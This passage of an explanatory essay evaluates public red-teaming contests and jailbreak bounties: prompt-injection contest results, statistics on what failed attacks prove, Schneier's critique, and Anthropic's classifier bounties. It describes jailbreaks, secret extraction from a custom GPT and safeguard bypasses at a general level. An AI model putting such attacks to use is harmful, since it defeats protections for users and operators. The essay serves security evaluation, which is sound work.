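| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44% to 81%, depending on the model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (150 attacks) | 12% to 69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276 attacks) | None on Opus, 1% on Sonnet, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that beats the strongest model therefore threatens nearly every other model too, so its finder has good reason to warn other companies. The strongest models are better protected, because attackers cannot simply practice on a weak model that they can download. Newer models can also resist attacks much better. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, failed on 16% of the collected attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

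### A few dozen people did most of the work

Dziemian and colleagues found that the top 50 entrants accounted for about 88% each of attempts, submissions and successes. That comes to roughly 150 successes per entrant, compared with an average of between two and three for the other 414.

The researchers take this as a sign that a few skilled people had a large influence, but it may mostly reflect persistence. If the same 50 people led every count, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and tried far more. Either way, the results depend heavily on what a few dozen people chose to do. Some of the rates might have been quite different if another few dozen had entered, with different favorite methods.

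The order of the models is probably more reliable than the exact rates. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more attackers did not have clearly higher rates. The order also stayed largely the same throughout the contest.

### Why a straight line is not good news

For each model, Dziemian and colleagues plotted the total number of successes against the number of attempts. Every plot was close to a straight line, so the last thousand attempts produced about as many successes as an earlier thousand.

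The curve shows no sign of flattening, as it would have if entrants had used up a model's weaknesses and found it harder to succeed. Someone who kept attacking after the contest closed would presumably have kept succeeding at about the same rate.

But the line doesn't show that the models had an endless supply of different flaws either. Nobody fixed the models during the contest, so an attack that worked once could work again. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one word changed counted as new. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes after n attempts is p × n, which is a straight line even if every success exploits the same flaw.

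To see flaws run out, one would have to count each flaw only once. Suppose that a model has 50 flaws, all equally easy to find, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of hitting one of them. The expected number of different flaws found after n attempts is then about 50 × (1 − e^(−n/5,000)):

| Attempts | Expected successes | Different flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 32 |
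| 10,000 | 100 | 43 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 49 |

Between the 10,000th and 20,000th attempts, the entrants succeed another hundred times but find only about six new flaws. A chart of total successes would still rise in a straight line, even though the entrants have found nearly all the flaws.

The real contest included some repetition. The researchers found 63 nearly identical attacks from one person that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For some models, the line became steeper for a while after entrants discovered a reusable attack. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger set of successful attacks may contain many copies of the same attack, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A company that receives 8,000 successful attacks may therefore have far fewer than 8,000 problems, and it should sort the attacks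 before training a model on them.

Organizers could learn more by fixing the flaws found so far halfway through a contest. If the entrants' success rate then fell and stayed low, they had probably been relying on a few flaws. If it soon recovered, the model had other flaws they could exploit.

### What contests do well

A contest can prove that a failure exists, even if people dispute the success rates. Before the contests, a company could say that an attack on its agent was only theoretical, but the contests have since recorded thousands of examples.

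Like open bounties, contests bring in people no company would have thought to hire. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organizers of the 2023 event, told ITPro Today that the public offers more diverse perspectives than a typical professional team. The best performer on Gray Swan's original contest website was a lawyer from Melbourne. But at DEF CON in 2024, most entrants were hackers, and most of them tried to get past the filter.

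Contests allow fairer comparisons between models than companies' own tests, in which each company chooses its own attacks and decides what counts as a failure. In a contest, entrants face the same scenarios and judges for every model, and if the models' names are hidden, entrants cannot favor one. The US government's CAISI, in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, adds that people adapt to a defense as a real attacker would. A fixed list of old attacks cannot adapt, and developers may already have trained their models to resist everything on it.

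Contest data can help companies repair their models. After the second contest, each participating company received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American government institutes received everything. The public got the test scenarios and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. This seems a reasonable compromise, although outsiders cannot check most of the successful attacks.

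Gray Swan also uses contest attacks to test later models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 19 contests and covers models as recent as November's GPT-6.2 Astra. In its test of safeguards against chemical weapons requests, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Companies don't have to act on the data they receive. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that developers had mostly given muted public responses to research on jailbreaks, and that the weaknesses had usually persisted. Companies have since become more willing to fund contests, which suggests that they find the results useful. But the published papers don't link particular attacks to particular fixes, so it is hard to tell how much the contests have improved the models.

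### What contests miss

Entrants look for what the rules reward. Neither of the two large contests paid anyone to discover that a chatbot gives women worse medical advice or slowly makes a lonely user more dependent on it. With such harms, there is no single moment when a judge can declare that an entrant has succeeded. The 2024 rule at DEF CON left more room for these harms because entrants could choose any claim in the model card, but each report then needed something like a small scientific review. The judges managed to review 200 reports this way but could not have reviewed 62,000.

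Slow and expensive attacks are also rare in contests. For an average of $3 or $5 per success, nobody would spend months building a convincing fake company or earning the trust of someone who maintains popular software, but a criminal who expects to steal a million dollars might. The second contest also allowed only one piece of planted text and one response from the agent, so it could not test attacks that develop over several exchanges.

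Both contests tested models with imitation tools rather than complete products, and the second also left out the companies' filters. A real company might notice a strange payment, limit what the agent can do or ask the user to confirm. These protections could stop many attacks that succeeded in the simulation. A real product can also have weaknesses that the simulation lacks. The bicycle shop's agent might resist every planted note in a simulation while the shop's real order system shows customers' addresses to anyone who types a number.

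### The relaunched Arena

On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan reopened its contest website, the Arena, with a new design and a contest, IPI Black, on indirect prompt injection. The prizes total $300,000, which Gray Swan's *Latest News* calls the largest pool ever. The Arena's first contest, in 2024, offered $40,000 and drew 631 people (Gray Swan, 2024).

Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes and that new scenarios would be added weekly until November 2. Papers on the two earlier contests took months to appear, so a full account of this one may not be public until 2027.

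The Arena's rules require a person to direct each agent being tested, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. The tests run in sandboxes, which the company and outside testers first attack to see whether an agent could escape. Staff then watch for signs that one has. A chatbot contest in 2023 hardly needed such precautions, because a chatbot could only write text.

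Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to test the leading models has shrunk. In 2024 a clever entrant could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, since the entrant may have to set up a website or understand how several tools work together. About 15,000 people have joined the Arena's online community, but Fredrikson said keeping them interested takes a lot of work. The new site therefore has permanent exercises for beginners, training certificates and a way for the best entrants to move on to professional testing.

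A shrinking pool of testers would make contest results harder to interpret. If fewer attacks succeed next year, the models may have improved, or some of the 50 people who do most of the testing may have found better-paid jobs. Gray Swan may hire some of them itself. It also runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted testers sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

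Fredrikson says that every model on the public Arena has its guardrails in place. If these include the separate filters that companies switched off for the previous contest, the new results should better reflect the products people use, but they won't be directly comparable with the old ones.

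## What does it prove if nobody breaks the chatbot?

Entrants broke every model in the two large contests, but a smaller contest can easily end without a winner. Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop hides a code word in a custom GPT's instructions, tells the GPT to keep it secret, and offers $500 to the first person who extracts it. Builders cannot read users' conversations with their GPTs, so entrants have to send in theirs. After a month the owner has 3,000 messages from entrants, and none of the GPT's answers contains the code word. The owner wonders whether it is safe to put the supplier prices back into the price list.

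### What 3,000 failures can show

The simplest calculation treats every message as an independent attempt with the same probability p of producing a leak. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. After 3,000 failed attempts, the owner can rule out a p of 1%, which would make such a run practically impossible, but not a p of 0.01%, which would produce one about 74% of the time.

Statisticians often draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no leak is exactly 5%:

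p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is approximately 3/n, so 3,000 messages give a bound of 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but we cannot tell from the contest whether a GPT never leaks or leaks once in several thousand messages.

A rate of 0.1% is still high for a secret. If the GPT later received 50,000 hostile messages, that rate would produce about 50 leaks, and one is enough to expose the secret. (An attack this unreliable would also fall far short of the 50% rule in OpenAI's safety bounty.) To be fairly sure that 50,000 messages would produce no leak, the owner would need a rate of about one in a million. Demonstrating that would take about three million hostile messages without a leak.

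The messages are also unlikely to be independent, because many entrants will have read about the same tricks. Suppose they only repeated ten well-known ones, and each trick either works on this GPT or doesn't. The owner has then tested ten things, and the formula gives a much higher bound:

| Different tricks among the 3,000 messages | Upper bound on the share of such tricks that work |
|---|---|
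| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 26% |

Repeating a request has a little value, since a model may refuse it nine times and comply on the tenth. But the owner would learn more by sorting the messages into groups than by counting them.

### Why even 26% is too generous

The calculation assumes that future attackers will resemble the entrants. A serious attacker reads each refusal, changes the request and tries again, so the tenth attempt may be much better than the first. Attackers can also use tricks invented after the contest.

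The best attackers may not have entered. A $500 prize pays a professional for a few hours at most, and only if nobody else wins first. An entrant who did extract the code word might have sent in only the failed conversations. That would make little sense for a made-up code word, but it might make sense for a secret that a competitor would buy.

The owner could also have overlooked a leak, because a search for the code word will miss an answer that gives the word in another form. If the search catches only half of all leaks, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

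The GPT that the entrants attacked may soon run on a different model. When a model is no longer available, OpenAI automatically switches custom GPTs to a similar current one. The shop's instructions stay the same, but the new model may be better or worse at keeping the code word secret. The 3,000 messages sent to the old model are very little evidence of how the new one will do.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

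When testers do find flaws, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many are left. Suppose the owner asks two teams, working separately, to report every way the GPT breaks the shop's rules, such as quoting a wrong price or promising too large a discount. One team finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and six are on both lists.

The first team had found six of the second team's 20 flaws, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the flaws in the GPT, then its 30 flaws imply a total of 100:

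total ≈ 30 × 20 ÷ 6 = 100

Together the teams found 30 + 20 − 6 = 44 different flaws, which leaves 56 unfound. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

With so few shared flaws the estimate is imprecise. Four in common would have implied a total of 150, and eight would have implied 75. A bigger problem is that the method assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the total look smaller than it is. The same three numbers could come from a GPT with 500 flaws:

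| | Flaws in the GPT | First team finds | Second team finds | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Hard to find | 490 | 21 | 14 | 0.6 |
| Total | 500 | 30 | 20 | 6 |

In this case, the teams missed 456 flaws instead of 56. Similar training has the same effect, because people who learned from the same examples tend to look in the same places.

The estimate can be too high if the teams divide the work between them, or if the owner fails to notice that two reports describe the same flaw. But when the teams work independently, the estimate is usually too low, so the owner should treat 56 as close to a minimum.

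### Schneier's case against cracking contests

Long before chatbots, companies offered prizes to anyone who could break their encryption or firewalls, then advertised that nobody had. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (1998) called such contests "a terrible way to demonstrate security."

Contest rules are usually unfair to the attacker. Professional codebreakers assume that an attacker knows how the system works, and they treat any weakness as a finding. In a contest, attackers typically aren't told the design and can succeed in only one way. In the mid-1980s, the designers of an encryption method called FEAL published an encrypted message and offered a prize for reading it. Nobody won, but researchers later broke FEAL repeatedly.

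Nobody controls who does the analysis or what they try, either. Schneier asked whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest have done 1,000 hours of analysis, since they may all have tried the same attacks and may not be skilled analysts.

Finally, the prizes are too small. At $125 an hour, a conservative rate for an expert in 1998, a $10,000 prize was worth two weeks of work, and the expert had no guarantee of winning it. The bicycle shop's $500 would have been worth four hours.

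Schneier compared such a contest to offering $10,000 to the first person who breaks into his home and steals a book. If nobody does, perhaps no competent burglar heard about the offer, or perhaps one got in and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to steal.

He allowed for exceptions, such as the $10,000 his own company was offering for the best criticism of Twofish, an encryption method it had designed and published in full. The rules did not define a successful attack in advance, so any weakness could win.

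Schneier goes a little too far in saying that the burglary contest "proved nothing." If 200 experienced burglars had spent thousands of hours on his house and failed to get the book, he would have had some reason to trust his locks. He prefers years or decades of expert analysis, which also doesn't suit chatbots very well, because companies often replace a model within months. Still, all three of his complaints apply to the bicycle shop's contest. Anthropic's trials of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that block weapons-related questions and answers, are a harder test of his argument, because Anthropic spent much more and published the details.

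### The invited bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty for breaking an early version of the filters. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the filters blocked them at least three times. Each tried to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

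None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five.

Anthropic addressed some of Schneier's complaints. It told participants how the system was built, chose people partly for their experience, and usually let them revise a report after learning which answers had passed. It also used usage logs and a survey to estimate that participants had spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues warn that the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

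Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour. Participants could earn money for partial success, which is better than winner-takes-all, but the average pay was far below Schneier's rate from 27 years earlier.

The definition of success also attracted criticism. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic required this because making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If someone needed ten detailed answers and had an independent 60% chance of getting each, they would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time. But real attackers can combine several jailbreaks and look up some of the missing steps. When Sharma and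 colleagues pooled each participant's reports, the most successful person had fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Publishing these partial results largely answers Willison's objection.

The biggest weakness was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so no company could have sold it. A system that refuses everything would have passed the same test perfectly.

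### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then let the public attack a model with newer filters. The rule of three also applies to hours of testing if the chance of success stays constant, so no success in 4,720 hours is compatible with a rate of up to about one per 1,600 hours. At that rate, a second test as long as the public challenge would produce two or three universal jailbreaks. The two systems were different, so this doesn't predict the public result, but the invited bounty gave Anthropic no strong reason to expect that the public would find none.

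According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, in more than 300,000 chats. They had a week to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four entrants got all eight answers in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had a universal jailbreak and that another came close. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

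If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it could have reported that nobody had beaten it. But entrants needed time to learn how the filters behaved, so five days without a success were weak evidence about what would happen on the sixth. In the large contests, total successes had grown at a constant rate from the start, but those models were much easier to break.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who kept setting them off. Both points are fair, but a criminal would have more than a week.

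### Later trials

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of four versions of the filters. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. The first version checked questions and answers separately. The second checked each answer together with its question, and the last two added a first check that used little computation, so that the more computationally demanding filter had less to process.

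| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 1 |
| With a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | None in the bounty |
| Version for everyday use | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | None |

The last version also refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so it lacked the prototype's advantage. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it was the most robust of the four, but the evidence is weak. If it had been no better than the earlier design, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the trials before testing the last two versions. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave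 testers sample questions with grading guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Those changes probably helped the attackers, which strengthens the case for the new filters.

The most important result is in a footnote. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Schneier warned about exactly this. Anthropic's shorter public summary omits this result.

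The case of Claude Fable 5 showed another limit of such results. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026 and had to suspend it three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company, two governments and several outside organizations had tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The suspension followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

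Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor bypass because every model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The company also rejected a separate claim by an AI hacker soon after the launch, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Schneier (2026) was more critical, writing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that Fable 5 was supposed to have guardrails against creating cyberattacks and "that restriction was bypassed within days."

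Anthropic had never promised to prevent every jailbreak. The government had to decide that week how much harm a narrow jailbreak could do, and it could not determine that from thousands of hours of testing that had found no universal one.

### Comparing attack success rates

Suppose the bicycle shop's owner rewrites the GPT's instructions and tests them again. Five of 100 tricks worked on the old version, and 40 of 100 work on the new one. The two versions could still be equally good if the owner tried each trick once on the old version and up to ten times on the new one, because a trick that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

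Researchers make the same mistake, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival, but its own method had 392 attempts at each harmful request and the rival had only one. The paper compares this to judging a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old drug by its three-year rate.

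They also repeated part of another study, on an older Meta model. When they made each request 50 times without a jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of that study's 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%. The two figures come from different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of the jailbreak's apparent power may have come from repetition.

Even a fair number of tries does not help if the test uses the wrong requests. One set of supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity and found that only one clearly did, so a model that answers the other nine has not necessarily failed.

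Mistakes by the judge can also create a difference where none exists. If a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the measured rate will on average be:

t × a + f × (1 − a)

In an example from the paper, attacks on two systems succeed exactly half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. When real successes are rare, failed attacks that the judge counts as successes can outnumber them. A judge that makes this mistake on 1% of failed attacks would report about 30 leaks from the shop's 3,000 messages even if there were none.

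*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. The same panel of five AI judges reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree for it to count. This should remove many false successes, but it doesn't recover real ones that the first judge missed. The panel may also judge one model's answers less accurately than another's.

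Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define exactly what they are measuring, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's accuracy for each model. Their criticism does not apply to tests meant only to show that a failure can happen.

The argument does apply to the trials by Cunningham and colleagues, who compared flaws per thousand attempts. An entrant who automates the work may send ten times as many messages for each flaw found, which lowers the rate even though the filter is no stronger. Cunningham and colleagues chose this measure because the amount of testing varied so much between systems. It is better than comparing raw totals, but it is fair only if the attempts were of similar quality.

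### When a failed attack is evidence

A failed attack is good evidence of security only if it would probably have succeeded against a weak system. Suppose the shop's owner initially puts the chance that the GPT is leaky at 50%. If a team that would break a leaky GPT 90% of the time tries and fails, that chance falls to about 9%. If the attackers are instead casual entrants who would break a leaky GPT only 20% of the time, their failure lowers the chance only to about 44%.

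The owner can find out how capable the entrants are by secretly giving some of them a copy without the instruction to keep the code word secret. If they can't get the code word out of that copy either, their failure with the real one proves very little. Sharma and colleagues did something similar after their bounty when they ran a sample of the attacks on models with fewer defenses. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training or filters, 14% with safety training, and 0.5% with both filters added as well. Even the first rate was low, probably because participants had distorted their questions to get them past the filters. The filters clearly helped, but most of these attacks would have failed without them.

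This is the best answer to Schneier. A contest without a winner can be useful evidence if its organizers know what the attackers could do and set it up so that a real weakness would probably show. The bicycle shop's contest and Anthropic's public challenge differ a good deal in this respect:

| What makes failure informative | The shop's contest | Anthropic's public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Known effort and skill | 3,000 messages from strangers | About 3,700 hours; skill mostly unknown |
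| Realistic access | The same as any customer's | Extra feedback from a grader, but only a week |
| A prize that matches the stakes | $500 | $10,000 and $20,000, announced on the third day |
| A fixed version | Until OpenAI changes the model | Filters unchanged all week |
| Published results | Whatever the owner chooses to say | Successes, hours and grading errors |
| Retests after repair | None | Later trials of new filters |

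Effort and skill are hard to measure, but a company can at least describe them. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose which version testers examined and when, what kinds of risk they looked for, and their backgrounds.

Testers also need to attack the whole product. In Anthropic's invited bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the company found that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the filter detected harmful content. Anthropic did not count this against the filter, which was right if the question was how good the filter is, but a user would still have received the text. Cunningham and colleagues say such errors can work as jailbreaks and recommend testing the complete system.

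No prize can match what a biological weapon might be worth to a terrorist. When the stakes are that high, it makes more sense to pay experts for their time, so they can afford to spend months on an attack that may never work. Schneier made the same point about encryption. A prize of a few thousand dollars would probably be enough for the shop's supplier prices, because a competitor is unlikely to spend more than that to get them.

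Testing a fixed version makes the result easier to interpret, but the result goes out of date sooner. The owner should record which model the entrants attacked and treat the result as out of date when OpenAI replaces that model. A standing program can partly solve this problem. Anthropic says its current bounty is meant to continuously assess the safeguards on its released models, although each result still applies only to the versions that people attacked.

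Organizers should set the closing date in advance and publish the result whatever it is. Otherwise a company could end a contest early because nobody had won yet, or run five contests and announce only the one that nobody won. They should also publish near misses, because a jailbreak that gets the chatbot to answer seven of eight questions may need only a little more work to get all eight.

A repaired safeguard needs to be tested again. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI, the US government's testing center, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Outside testing is much better than relying on the company's own figure. But the 99% figure applies to one known technique, and attackers can use others.

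The bicycle shop can do something similar on a small scale. When OpenAI switches the GPT to a new model, the owner can resend the old 3,000 messages in a few hours, if OpenAI's message limits allow it. If any of them gets the code word out, the new model is worse in at least one respect. If none does, the owner knows only that the old tricks failed this time, and will have to offer the $500 again to find out about new ones.
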